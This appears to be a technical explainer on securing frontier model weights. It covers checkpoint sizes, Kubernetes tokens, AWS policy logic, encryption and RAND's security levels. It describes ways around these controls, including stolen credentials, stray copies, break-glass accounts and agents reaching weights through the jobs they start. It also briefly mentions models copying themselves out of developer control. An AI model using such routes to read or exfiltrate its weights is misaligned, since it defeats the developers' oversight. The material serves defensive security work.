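# Access control for frontier model weights: who may read a checkpoint, with what credential, and what is logged

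## Model checkpoints and the people, jobs and services that read them

Access control for model weights is the set of rules and systems an AI company uses to decide who may read the files that hold its trained models. Most of the methods come from ordinary computer security. The files are unusual mainly in their value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose maker does not release the weights, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who copies the files gets the model that money paid for.

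Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and predicts the next piece of text. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them over many steps until the predictions improve. Weights are also called parameters, and a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) can have hundreds of billions of them.

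A person who has copied the weights needs little else to run the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) lists hardware and the architecture, which is the plan of layers that the weights fit into. Many engineers know the architecture, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

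A copied weights file lacks most of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs separate programs on its servers that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of dangerous material. These programs are not part of the weights. Trained refusals are, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone who holds the weights could strip such safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version. The developer can close a customer's account, but it cannot revoke access to a file on someone else's disk.

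The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Both statements can be true if a leak by someone who held the files legitimately does not count as theft. Access rules that only keep outsiders out would not prevent such a leak, because the person responsible already has permission to read the files.

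### What a checkpoint contains

Training a frontier model takes weeks or months on thousands of processors, and some of them fail along the way. The training job therefore saves copies of its state, called checkpoints, at intervals. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists the contents of a checkpoint at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok: the weights, the optimiser state, and small items such as the step number and the states of the data loader and random number generator.

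The optimiser adjusts the weights. The most common type, Adam, keeps three numbers for every parameter: a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that summarise past adjustments. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains that training cannot resume successfully without these numbers. They make up most of the checkpoint.

The example used throughout is an invented model with one trillion parameters, trained for 60 days on 10,000 machines. Each weight takes 2 bytes, and each of the three values stored per parameter for the Adam optimizer takes 4 bytes.

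- Weights alone: 10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB)
- Resumable checkpoint: 10¹² × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 14 TB

Published figures agree with this arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives about 840 gigabytes (GB) for a model of 70 billion parameters, or 12 bytes per parameter, because it leaves out the 2-byte weights. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, put Adam's memory use at six times that of the weights, which is also 12 bytes per parameter.

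A thief who wants to run the model can ignore the optimiser state and take only the 2 TB of weights. The thief may need even less, since RAND notes that versions with only 4 bits per weight perform decently, and the example model would take up half a terabyte at that precision. The optimiser state still needs the same protection as the weights, because it contains a precise copy of each parameter, which is the same model in another format.

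The 14 TB example checkpoint would normally be saved as many files, called shards, one from each processor. Split evenly over 10,000 machines, it comes to 1.4 GB per machine. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports between 1 MB and 4 GB per processor for Meta's Llama 3.

A training run also produces many checkpoints. The Chinese company DeepSeek's cluster typically saves one every five minutes, according to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024). At that pace the example run would produce 17,280 checkpoints totaling about 242,000 TB, slightly more than the entire storage system that Meta built for training Llama 3. A developer has to delete most of them but can keep some. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports 360 saved checkpoints for an openly documented model of 65 billion parameters. The same number in the example would fill about 5,000 TB. A policy that protects only the finished model would leave the checkpoints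 from the last days of training exposed, even though they would probably differ little from it.

### The readers of one checkpoint

RAND distinguishes five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, deployment inside the company, deployment to the public through an online interface, and deployment on the premises of another organisation. A single checkpoint can pass through all of them. Its readers in the running example are these:

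| Reader | What it needs from the checkpoint | Usual occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Training job | All 14 TB | Restart after a crash or a code change |
| Evaluation jobs | The weights, 2 TB | Tests of quality during and after training |
| Fine-tuning jobs | The weights, 2 TB | Start of each later training stage |
| Inference servers | The weights, 2 TB or less | Start-up of each running copy of the model |
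| Copy and backup tools | Every byte, whatever it means | New data centre, archive, change of format |
| Researchers | Anything from a few layers to all the weights | Debugging, study of the model's internals |
| Administrators | Nothing in the contents | Upkeep of the storage system |
| Cloud provider staff | Nothing in the contents | Upkeep of rented hardware |
| AI agents | Whatever the job they start needs | Experiments run on a researcher's behalf |

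The training job often rereads its own checkpoints. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, about 8.6 a day, and only three needed significant manual intervention. Wan, Liu and colleagues report a lower rate at ByteDance, with 175 incidents in a three-month job and 125 in a one-month job, both on 9,600 processors. At Meta's rate, the 60-day example would restart about 520 times and read about 7,000 TB. The true number would probably be higher, since failures become more frequent as the number of machines grows.

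Permission to read a checkpoint has to belong to the job as a whole, including machines that join after it starts. Limiting each machine to the shard it wrote would break the restart. Engineers remove faulty machines and change how the work is divided, so eight saved shards may have to load into six workers, and a worker then needs data that another one saved. ByteDance also keeps spare machines ready to join a job when others fail.

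Some restarts don't use the central storage. The newer ByteDance system saves each machine's state in its own memory and disks and in those of other machines, and recovers from these copies because fetching terabytes over the ordinary network takes too long. This makes training more reliable, but it also leaves copies of the weights in places that the storage system's log does not cover.

Evaluation and fine-tuning add more readers. In a 2024 paper, Wan and colleagues counted how many times over six months jobs at ByteDance had to load a checkpoint into a different arrangement of processors. Resumed training accounted for 1,870 loads, moves from one training stage to another for 13,080, and evaluation for 19,844. The count covers text, image and video models. It omits loads in which the arrangement stayed the same, so it understates ordinary restarts and is not a total of reads. The loads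 counted still average about 190 a day, and more than half were for evaluation.

Inference servers, which run the finished model for users, read the weights when they start. One running copy of the 2 TB model in the example would need at least four servers with eight 80 GB processors each, the type that Meta used for Llama 3, and a popular service runs many copies. If the model runs on a customer's premises, that customer's staff and machines can also read the weights.

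Copy and backup tools are easy to overlook because they don't use the model, but they create more files to protect. At ByteDance, for example, starting a job on a different number of processors used to require a separate job that downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded a new version. Each new version needs the same protection as the original, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way around a security system.

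Researchers read weights for reasons that are harder to foresee, such as finding the cause of a fault or studying how the model arrives at an answer. According to RAND, popular software for both purposes requires full access to the weights. RAND also warns that researchers may copy weights to a separate server for convenience, leaving untracked copies. Someone who can change a job's code can make it pass on anything the job is allowed to read, so RAND treats code that can access the weights as being as sensitive as direct access. Changes to jobs are routine. Wan and colleagues recorded 9,582 manual restarts for changes to code or data in three months of ByteDance's training jobs.

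Administrators and cloud staff do not need to read checkpoints, but they often control the machines that store them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) includes both employees and contractors among the insiders who might misuse privileged access to copy a model. Encryption helps prevent this if the people who run the disks do not also hold the decryption keys.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, are the newest readers. An agent that runs experiments starts the same evaluation and fine-tuning jobs as a researcher, and if it works under the researcher's identity, the records show only the researcher. It may also have access to the weights of the model it runs on. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers calls for measures to prevent a model from copying itself out of the developer's control.

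### Reading the file and querying the model

Most people who use a model never read its weights. They send text to a server, which runs the model and returns text. A thousand-word answer is about 6 KB. A bulk read of the example model's weights transfers 2 TB, over 300 million times as much, and gives the reader a copy that works without the server.

An attacker who sends enough queries may be able to infer part of a model's weights, or train an imitation on its answers. The experts RAND interviewed agreed that nobody yet knew how feasible such attacks were. But every query passes through the developer's filters and limits, which do not apply to a stolen file.

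RAND argues that most legitimate uses do not need flexible access to the full weights, including some that seem to. For example, a researcher could fine-tune a model through two narrow functions, without opening the weights file. The first function would take input in numerical form and return the output of the model's last layer. The second would take the corrections computed for that layer and return the corrections for the input.

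Such an interface needs careful design because it can still leak the weights. If a function returns one weight at a time, a short program can extract the weights by calling it a trillion times. A function that lets the caller define how the system scores the model's output can leak weights in a similar way. The risk depends on how much information about the weights an interface gives out over all its uses. The weights' size helps the defender because terabytes of outgoing data are easy to notice, and Anthropic limits outgoing network traffic for that reason.

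### The vocabulary of access

In security engineering, a principal is any identity that can request access, whether it belongs to a person, a training job, a service or an AI agent. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request. Authorisation then determines whether to allow the request under a policy, which is the set of rules for which principals may do what to which files, and under what conditions. A credential is data that a principal presents as proof, such as a password or a secret key. A read log records which principal read which file, when and from where.

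Access control for model checkpoints works much like a hospital's records room. The clerk checks a doctor's badge, looks up whether that doctor may see the patient's file, and records the loan.

Even the lowest of RAND's security levels calls for a log of which account accessed the weights and when, but several people and jobs can share an account. If forty jobs and six researchers share one, the log records all their reads under a single principal.

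Sharing of this kind is tempting because machines do most of the reading. In the example, they read checkpoints at all hours after unplanned crashes, and a delay leaves 10,000 machines idle. People seldom need the file itself. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with permission falls to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A company could in principle give its jobs broad access and its staff very little, but both often use the same storage, and a job may carry a long-lived key, a secret that keeps working until someone revokes or replaces it. An engineer who copies that key from the job's configuration and uses it on another machine presents the same credential as the job, so the storage system returns the file unless the policy checks something besides the key.

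## How a policy and a short-lived credential decide a checkpoint read

With a workload identity, a job does not need a long-lived key in its configuration. The platform that runs the job issues a signed statement identifying the job, and a token service exchanges that statement for a short-lived credential. The policy then determines which files the job can read with that credential.

Suppose run 42, the 60-day training run in the example, has just crashed. Its 10,000 machines need to read the last checkpoint before training can continue.

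### From job submission to log line

Run 42 uses Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts programs on clusters of machines and restarts them when they fail. Kubernetes runs each copy of a program in a unit called a pod, and run 42 has one pod per machine.

An engineer, or a program that restarts failed jobs, first submits a job description that specifies the program to run, the number of machines and a service account, which is an identity for software. As Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* explains, a pod whose description names no service account runs under one called "default". Jobs in the same namespace (a named division of the cluster) that leave the field blank therefore share an identity, so a policy cannot distinguish between them. Permission to submit jobs also needs to be restricted, because anyone who can start pods in run 42's namespace can start one under that run's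 training identity.

Kubernetes then assigns each pod to a machine. A program on that machine, the kubelet, requests an identity token for the pod from the cluster's central server. Under the design in Kubernetes' *Bound Service Account Tokens*, the server issues tokens to a kubelet only for pods on its own machine, and each token belongs to one pod. The job has presented no password or key so far, and its identity rests on the server's record of where it is running.

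The token is a short piece of text that the server signs with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the text is genuine. A token for one pod of run 42 would include these fields:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | training-cluster | Identifies the cluster that signed the token |
| Subject | system:serviceaccount:run-42:trainer | Names the principal: the account "trainer" in the namespace "run-42" |
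| Audience | token-service | Names the system that should accept the token |
| Issued at | 09:00 | Start of the token's life |
| Expiry | 10:00 | End of the token's life |
| Pod | trainer-0173 and a unique number | Ties the token to one copy of the program |

The credential's default lifetime in Kubernetes is one hour. Its subject includes the namespace because two namespaces can contain accounts with the same name. A policy that checked only for "trainer" would admit the training job of every run that uses that account name.

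The pod sends this token to the token service, which checks the signature, issuer, audience and expiry, then looks up what the token's subject may access. The service returns a storage credential that works for one hour and only in run 42's folder. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard protocol for such exchanges, and cloud providers have their own versions. Red Hat's *Using bound service account tokens* describes one for AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, in which the token authenticates the job to a role (an identity with its own permissions) and the pod receives temporary credentials.

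The pod can now request its shard of the checkpoint. The storage system confirms that the credential is genuine and current, checks that the policy allows the read, and sends the 1.4 GB shard. It also logs the principal, the file and the time. The other 9,999 pods request their shards in the same way. If each pod fetches its own credential, the run's 520 or so restarts require about 5.2 million exchanges with the token service, in bursts of 10,000. A token service that can't handle a burst will delay the whole run.

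All 10,000 pods have the same subject, so each can read the whole checkpoint, as restarts require. If the token service copies the pod field into the storage credential, the field can help investigators trace a read to one machine. It doesn't restrict what a pod can read, so an intruder who controls a single machine can still read all 14 TB.

Kubernetes keeps no central record of the tokens it issues, so an administrator cannot revoke a single stolen token. Deleting and recreating the service account invalidates every token issued under it, which for run 42 means the tokens of all 10,000 pods. Deleting only the affected pod is less disruptive, and Kubernetes rejects that pod's token within about a minute of the pod's deletion time. But an outside service that checks only the signature and the expiry accepts the token until it expires.

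If someone steals the token in the table and an administrator deletes the pod at 09:10, the thief can still present the token at 09:59 and receive a storage credential that lasts until 10:59. The token service could prevent most of this continued access by checking each token with Kubernetes before issuing a credential, but this would add a request to each exchange.

### The permission formula

AWS combines all the policies that apply to a request into one decision. According to AWS (2025), the system refuses every request unless a policy allows it, except for requests from the account's root user. An explicit denial in any applicable policy overrides every permission.

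Three kinds of policy limit a job or person that uses a temporary credential. The identity policy gives the general permissions of a role. The permissions boundary is a ceiling that an administrator sets on what the identity policy can grant. The session policy applies to one credential and ends with it. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the first two as an intersection, meaning that an action must appear in both, and the session policy narrows the result in the same way. If each policy is a set of permitted actions on particular files, the rule is:

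E = (I ∩ S ∩ B) − D

E is the effective permission, I the identity policy, S the session policy and B the boundary. D contains everything that any policy explicitly denies. The table applies the formula to four principals and shows the researcher before and after approval.

| Principal | I allows | S allows | B allows | D denies | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | Read and write, all runs | Read and write, run 42 | Read and write, all runs | Requests from outside the cluster | Read and write in run 42, from inside the cluster |
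| Evaluation job | Read weights, all runs | Read one checkpoint of run 42 | Read, all runs | Optimiser state; requests from outside the cluster | Read the weights of one checkpoint, from inside the cluster |
| Inference server | Read all released models | Read one released model | Read, all folders | Folders of training runs; requests from outside the cluster | Read one released model, from inside the cluster |
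| Researcher without approval | Read weights, run 42 | Read one checkpoint of run 42 | Read, all runs | Reads of weights without approval | Nothing |
| Researcher with approval | Read weights, run 42 | Read one checkpoint of run 42 | Read, all runs | Reads of weights without approval | Read the weights of one checkpoint |

Every training job uses the same role, so the role's identity policy covers all runs. Only the session policy limits this job to run 42. No policy allows the job to delete files, so an intruder in the job could not delete the checkpoints. They could still overwrite them, and the originals would be lost unless the storage system keeps old versions.

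For the evaluation job, the denial protects the optimiser state if someone later broadens the identity policy, which currently covers only weights. This matters because the optimiser state is as sensitive as the weights. The denial requires the training software to save the two in separate files.

The researcher's case depends on two-party approval, a control that Anthropic has publicly described using. A storage system cannot check directly whether a colleague has consented, so the credential has to carry the approval as an attribute. The researcher files a request for a particular checkpoint, and a second person approves it in a separate system. The token service then issues a credential labelled "approved", and the denial no longer applies. This works only if the researcher cannot add the label. An administrator who can edit the denial without a second person's approval could also read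 the weights without it.

The simple formula leaves out two things. Organisations can set policies for all their accounts, which add further sets to the intersection. Files can also have policies of their own, called resource policies, and these can bypass some of the limits. For a role and a file in the same AWS account, the fuller rule is roughly:

E = (O ∩ (Rₛ ∪ ((I ∪ Rᵣ) ∩ S ∩ B))) − D

O is what the organisation's policies allow. Rᵣ is what the resource policy grants to the role, and Rₛ is what it grants directly to one session, the period during which a principal uses a temporary credential. Only a grant to the role is subject to the session policy and the boundary. If someone adds a line to the storage policy that lets the session "alice-debug" read run 42, neither of those limits will stop Alice, but the explicit denial of reads without approval still will. A rule that must hold in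 every case therefore belongs in D, because leaving a permission out of the other policies is not enough.

Session policies have a similar gap. In AWS, whoever requests a temporary credential may attach a session policy, but without one the credential carries the role's full permissions. A thief with run 42's identity token could request the training role without a session policy and gain access to every run. To prevent this, the company can let only its own token service request credentials for the role and have that service write the session policy based on the identity token's subject.

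### Rules by role, attribute and run

The ways a company can write its policies differ in how many rules they need and how they fail. Suppose a company starts 300 training runs a year, each with five kinds of reader: training jobs, evaluation jobs, fine-tuning jobs, inference jobs and researchers.

Role-based rules give each kind of reader one set of permissions, so five rules are enough. But a stolen evaluation credential opens the weights of all 300 runs. Roles also tend to accumulate permissions, because a permission added for one job goes to every job with that role. *Back to the Future*, a post by staff at NIST, the US standards institute, lists broad role-based permissions among the problems that remain after organisations adopt modern access systems.

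Attribute-based rules compare labels, so a single rule can let an evaluation job read any weights whose run label matches its own. The company still needs only about five rules, and a stolen credential gives access to only one run's weights. Attributes can also include the time of day or whether a run has ended. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists one standard of this type, Next Generation Access Control. The standard represents users, files and their attributes as a graph and can update policies in response to events.

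The labels are the weak point. Someone who changes a file's label from run 42 to run 43 gives another team access to it without changing any rule. Copying tools may drop labels, and a badly written rule may treat two blank labels as a match.

Per-run rules name each run separately. Five readers and 300 runs a year would require 1,500 rules, which software would have to generate. The rules are narrow at first, but they become too broad if nobody deletes them when a run ends. An error in a file pattern can also make a rule too broad. For example, a rule for every path that begins with "run-4" also covers runs 40 to 49.

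The example combines a few roles with session policies that the token service writes for each run. The company maintains five role rules, and each per-run limit expires with its credential. This requires a lot of trust in the token service, because an intruder there could issue credentials for any run, and only the boundaries and explicit denials would limit what those credentials could do.

### Encrypted files and separate keys

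With envelope encryption, a reader needs a second permission, in addition to permission to read the file, to get the weights. The software that saves a checkpoint generates a random data key, typically 32 bytes long, and encrypts the checkpoint with it. A key management service then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the service. The company stores the encrypted data key next to the checkpoint.

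To read the checkpoint, a job fetches the file and the encrypted data key from storage. It sends only the encrypted key to the key service, which checks its own policy, decrypts the 32-byte key and returns it. The job then uses that key to decrypt the checkpoint, so the key service never handles the 14 TB file. A company that replaces its master key only has to re-encrypt the data keys.

Storage administrators and cloud staff who have no permission at the key service can move, copy and back up the encrypted files but cannot read them. AWS supports this separation by requiring an encryption key's own policy to explicitly allow access, whereas for a typical file, permission in either the identity policy or the resource policy is enough. But a key policy can also allow the account's identity policies to grant access to the key, and an administrator who controls those policies can then grant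 access to both the files and the key.

Many cloud storage services can encrypt and decrypt files for the customer. This protects the weights if someone steals a disk, and the service can still require a separate permission for the key, but the service handles the unencrypted weights. If the job decrypts the file itself, the storage service handles only encrypted data.

The company also has to decide how many data keys to use. With one key for all of run 42, a job that receives it for a single evaluation could decrypt any of the 17,280 checkpoints it can obtain. A separate key for each checkpoint limits the job to the checkpoint it is evaluating. Separate keys also make deletion more reliable, because destroying a checkpoint's key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. This doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted, and a job that has received a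 data key can keep it after losing permission.

Hardware attestation lets the key service check the machine as well as the credential. As the machine starts, a security chip or the processor records a fingerprint of the software the machine loads and signs the record with a key that traces back to the hardware's manufacturer. If the fingerprint is on the key service's approved list, the service sends the data key, encrypted so that only the protected part of that machine can decrypt it. An engineer who copies the job's credentials to a laptop can get the encrypted file but not the key to decrypt it.

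This check suits inference servers better than training jobs, because any change to the recorded software changes the fingerprint. At ByteDance, changes to code or data caused about 105 manual restarts a day. If half of those restarts involved new code, someone would have to approve about 50 new fingerprints a day. A company can leave the training code out of the fingerprint, but the check then no longer covers the program that receives the weights. A matching fingerprint confirms only which software is running, and that software may still have flaws that an attacker can use.

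### Stolen credentials

An ordinary storage credential is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. Expiry limits how long a thief can use it, but its one-hour life can be long enough to copy the 2 TB example model. The copy takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. At one gigabit per second it takes almost four and a half hours, so the thief would need several credentials.

Binding a token to its rightful holder makes a stolen copy much less useful. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify a method for OAuth, a widely used standard for access tokens. It works as follows:

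1. The client (here, the training job) creates a pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. It signs its request for a token with the private key, and the token service ties the new token to the public key.
3. For every later request, the client signs a fresh proof. This covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The server checks the signature and confirms that the proof and the token belong to the same key.

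Someone who steals only the token cannot sign the proof, so the server refuses the request. A second internet standard, RFC 8705, achieves a similar result through the encrypted connection, using mutual TLS. In mutual TLS, the client proves its identity with a certificate and a private key, whereas in an ordinary secure connection only the server proves its identity. The token contains a fingerprint of the client's certificate, and the server rejects the token if it arrives over a connection that uses a different certificate.

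Both methods depend on keeping the private key where nobody can copy it, for example in a security chip. If the key sits in a file beside the token, a thief can take both. Neither method stops malicious code inside the job, which can use the key without copying it. Fett and colleagues discuss this problem for web applications and think that most likely no token-level defence is feasible, which leaves keeping the malicious code out. Such code could also sign proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere for later use. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the server has just chosen.

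The audience field offers less protection than binding. It stops a dishonest server from reusing a token at a different service, but a thief can still use the token at the service it was meant for. Fett and colleagues add that many organisations have found audience limits too cumbersome to apply.

Binding also needs support from the storage service. AWS's temporary credentials include a secret that signs each request and is never sent with it. But the secret is stored with the job, and anyone who copies the full credential can sign requests too. The table therefore includes a rule that denies requests from outside the cluster. This rule protects less than binding does, because a stolen credential still works on any machine inside the cluster, but it stops an engineer from using a credential copied to a laptop outside it.

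### Reads that the policy does not cover

Some clusters keep checkpoints on a shared file system, which many machines use as if it were a local disk. These systems often check only user and group numbers. A checkpoint might belong to user 5012 and group 300, and everyone in group 300 can read it. Such a file system has no field for the run, the approval or the expiry of the permission.

User numbers may be unreliable. In a common configuration of NFS, a protocol for sharing files over a network, the server accepts whatever user number the client machine sends, so an administrator of one client machine can pose as almost any user. Shared file systems also tend to check permissions when a program opens a file, so the program can keep reading that file after someone withdraws the permission. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with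 agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, similarly warns that if an AI agent system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

A company can work around some of this by controlling which folders a job can attach. The short-lived credential then determines whether the job can attach run 42's folder. Inside the folder, the file system's own rules apply, and the log may contain one entry for the whole folder instead of one for each file.

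A storage policy does not govern weights that a job has loaded into memory to run the model. An administrator of the machine, or anyone with a sufficiently powerful debugging tool, may be able to copy them, and revoking the job's credential does not prevent this. A crash can also write the contents of memory to a disk that the checkpoint policy does not cover. Some processors encrypt memory to keep administrators out, but the job's own code still has access to the weights.

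### Identities for AI agents

An AI agent that works with a researcher's credentials has all the researcher's permissions. NIST advises giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend making each agent a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys. They advise organisations to keep a registry of agents and refuse any agent not listed in it. They also recommend that agents authenticate to other services through mutual TLS and be unable to change their own permissions.

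OAuth's token exchange can represent an agent's work in two ways. In impersonation, the new token names only the researcher, so the storage system cannot tell that an agent is involved. In delegation, the token names the researcher as the subject and the agent as the actor. A policy can then require that both have permission:

E(agent acting for researcher) = E(researcher) ∩ E(agent)

Suppose the researcher can start evaluation jobs, read their scores and, with approval, read one checkpoint. The agent can do only the first two. When it acts for the researcher, it still cannot read the checkpoint, even if the researcher currently has approval.

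The intersection also helps with the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few permissions persuades an agent with more to act for them. If the person asking cannot read the weights, the agent cannot read them on that person's behalf. But the storage system can apply this rule only if the token names both parties and the policy checks both.

An agent may still reach the weights through the jobs it starts. The evaluation job has its own identity and can read the weights, so an agent that can change the evaluation code can read them too. Restricting the agent to evaluation programs that a person has reviewed would close this route but make the agent less useful for research.

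NIST warns that when agents ask for approval too often, people start to click "allow" without thinking. If agents can file requests for access to weights, the colleague who gives the second approval could fall into the same habit. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Reading a frontier model's weights is a sensitive task, so a company that followed this advice would keep agents away from the files.

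The standards for delegation are unfinished. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal, notes that existing specifications lack a consistent way to show, across different kinds of token, that an agent is acting for a person. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a project on agent identity and consists largely of questions, including how to handle delegated authority and how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk scheduled for November 2026. The project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and still invites feedback, but lists no practice guide yet. For now, companies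 that give agents access to checkpoints have to work out the details of delegation themselves.

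## What threat analyses, security standards and laws ask for

Tokens, policies and encryption keys can enforce almost any rule about who reads a checkpoint, but someone still has to decide how strict the rule should be. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, proposes rules for five levels of security. Several later documents build on the report, and some turn its advice into numbered controls.

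### How RAND reached its recommendations

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They range from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery and the military seizure of a data centre. RAND drew on published cases and on interviews with about 30 experts (32 in the methods chapter, 31 in the conclusion). Most of the experts worked in government security, the security industry or AI companies.

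The researchers listed an attack vector if they found a real attack that had used it. They also listed some vectors without a public example, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack likely or if several vouched for cases that remain secret.

The experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, according to how likely a single operation was to succeed. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are rough central estimates, not calculated averages. The scores are for a hypothetical target, an average technology company with basic security. They show how exposed such a company is, but not how much any particular control would help.

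Each security level matches one class of attacker. The researchers placed each measure against an attack vector in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector. They then adjusted the levels through further rounds of comment, without a fixed formula. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

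RAND did not test the controls, for example by having the same team attack a system with and without them, so its recommendations rest on expert judgement and past breaches. A past breach shows that an attack worked somewhere, but a trial would give stronger evidence that a given control would have stopped it. Published breaches are also a skewed sample. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

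### Ways around the access policy

Several of the 38 vectors let an attacker read a checkpoint without breaking the access system. The simplest is to find a working credential. RAND attributes exposed credentials to both careless users and badly designed systems, citing cases of keys left in public code. A long-lived key in run 42's job configuration would be such a design fault. One exposed credential can also lead to others. An attacker who gets into a poorly protected test server may find an administrator's password in its memory.

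Attackers can also steal extra copies of the weights. RAND mentions backups, researchers' temporary copies and checkpoints left over from training, some of which nobody remembers. If the program that deletes run 42's old checkpoints misses one in a thousand, about 17 of the 17,280 remain, and any from later in training would be worth stealing.

Many systems also have a second way to log in, for people who have forgotten a password, lost a security key or need urgent access. Administrators may be able to open another user's account. These routes tend to get less attention than the main login. An attacker has to search patiently for a weak route, but RAND expects it to be fairly easy to use once found. For instance, a hardware security key adds little protection if the help desk will replace a lost key after a phone call.

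Emergency access particularly worries the researchers. Experts told them that even well-defended organisations may give a few people in operations, legal departments or law enforcement "break glass" access, which can include every relevant encryption key. Such an account bypasses many of the other defences, and the explicit denials in the permission formula usually exempt it. Some account holders know little about technology and are easier targets, so a company could lose the weights through one lawyer's account even if it had a strict policy for thousands of jobs and researchers.

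### The five levels

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 should also have everything in SL1 and SL2. The table gives RAND's main requirements on people, storage and monitoring.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People with access | Where the weights are | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of employees | Mostly with ordinary cloud providers | Log of the account and time of each access |
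| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically | Relevant employees, including the whole development team concerned | On servers only, never on laptops | Records that nobody can edit; regular searches for stray copies, or a block on making them |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | At most 100, 50 or 20, depending on the type of access | A few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | Manual checks of samples; automatic alerts for unusual activity |
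| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | No new number; never third parties | Physically separate systems with hardware limits on output | Hardware protection for logs; an alert for any unfamiliar interaction |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No new number; nobody works alone | A completely isolated network or special hardware | Review by several people before information leaves the isolated network |

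Access control changes most between SL2 and SL3. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. It allows extra copies of the weights if each one meets the same rules. At SL3, researchers can no longer make their own copies or read the weights file directly.

SL3 sets a separate limit for each of three kinds of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. Up to 20 may have access that lets them copy the weights. Each full copy, such as one for a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive like the head of information security.

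SL3 also rules out standing access, so people must renew their permissions periodically, but RAND does not say how often. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and the company must prevent anyone from bypassing this rule through a forced update or direct access to the files. Security staff review sensitive actions before they happen, which RAND says may cause a significant delay.

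The SL3 monitoring measures include decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use. Any read of the fake copy sets off an alarm. RAND lists decoys but warns that many experts consider them ineffective.

At SL5, there is no longer an emergency route, spare key or recovery system. If the people responsible lose the key, they lose the data, which for run 42 could mean 60 days of training on 10,000 machines. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a failure that has stopped the service.

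These limits work because weights are a large file that a company can keep in a few places. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to the methods behind a model in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, and list 44 attack vectors. Because a method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, they recommend dividing knowledge among staff so that few people know all of it. A researcher without permission to read any checkpoint may still know enough to help a competitor train a similar model.

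### Limits on how much data can leave

RAND relies on output limits at the higher levels because they can stop a thief who has valid credentials. At SL3 it suggests capping the combined output of all users of such a system at less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, which is 20 GB for the 2 TB example model. It also suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly quota of 1 GB, with perhaps 50 accounts in total.

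For a model of this size, the two suggestions conflict. Fifty accounts limited to 1 GB a month each could extract 600 GB a year, which is 30 times the ceiling. One dishonest researcher would need almost 42 years to extract the half-terabyte version of the weights, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months. A company that adopts the quotas therefore also needs a limit on the total across accounts. RAND advises setting such limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, because a thief might compress them or need only part of them. In the example, that would reduce the annual ceiling to 2 GB.

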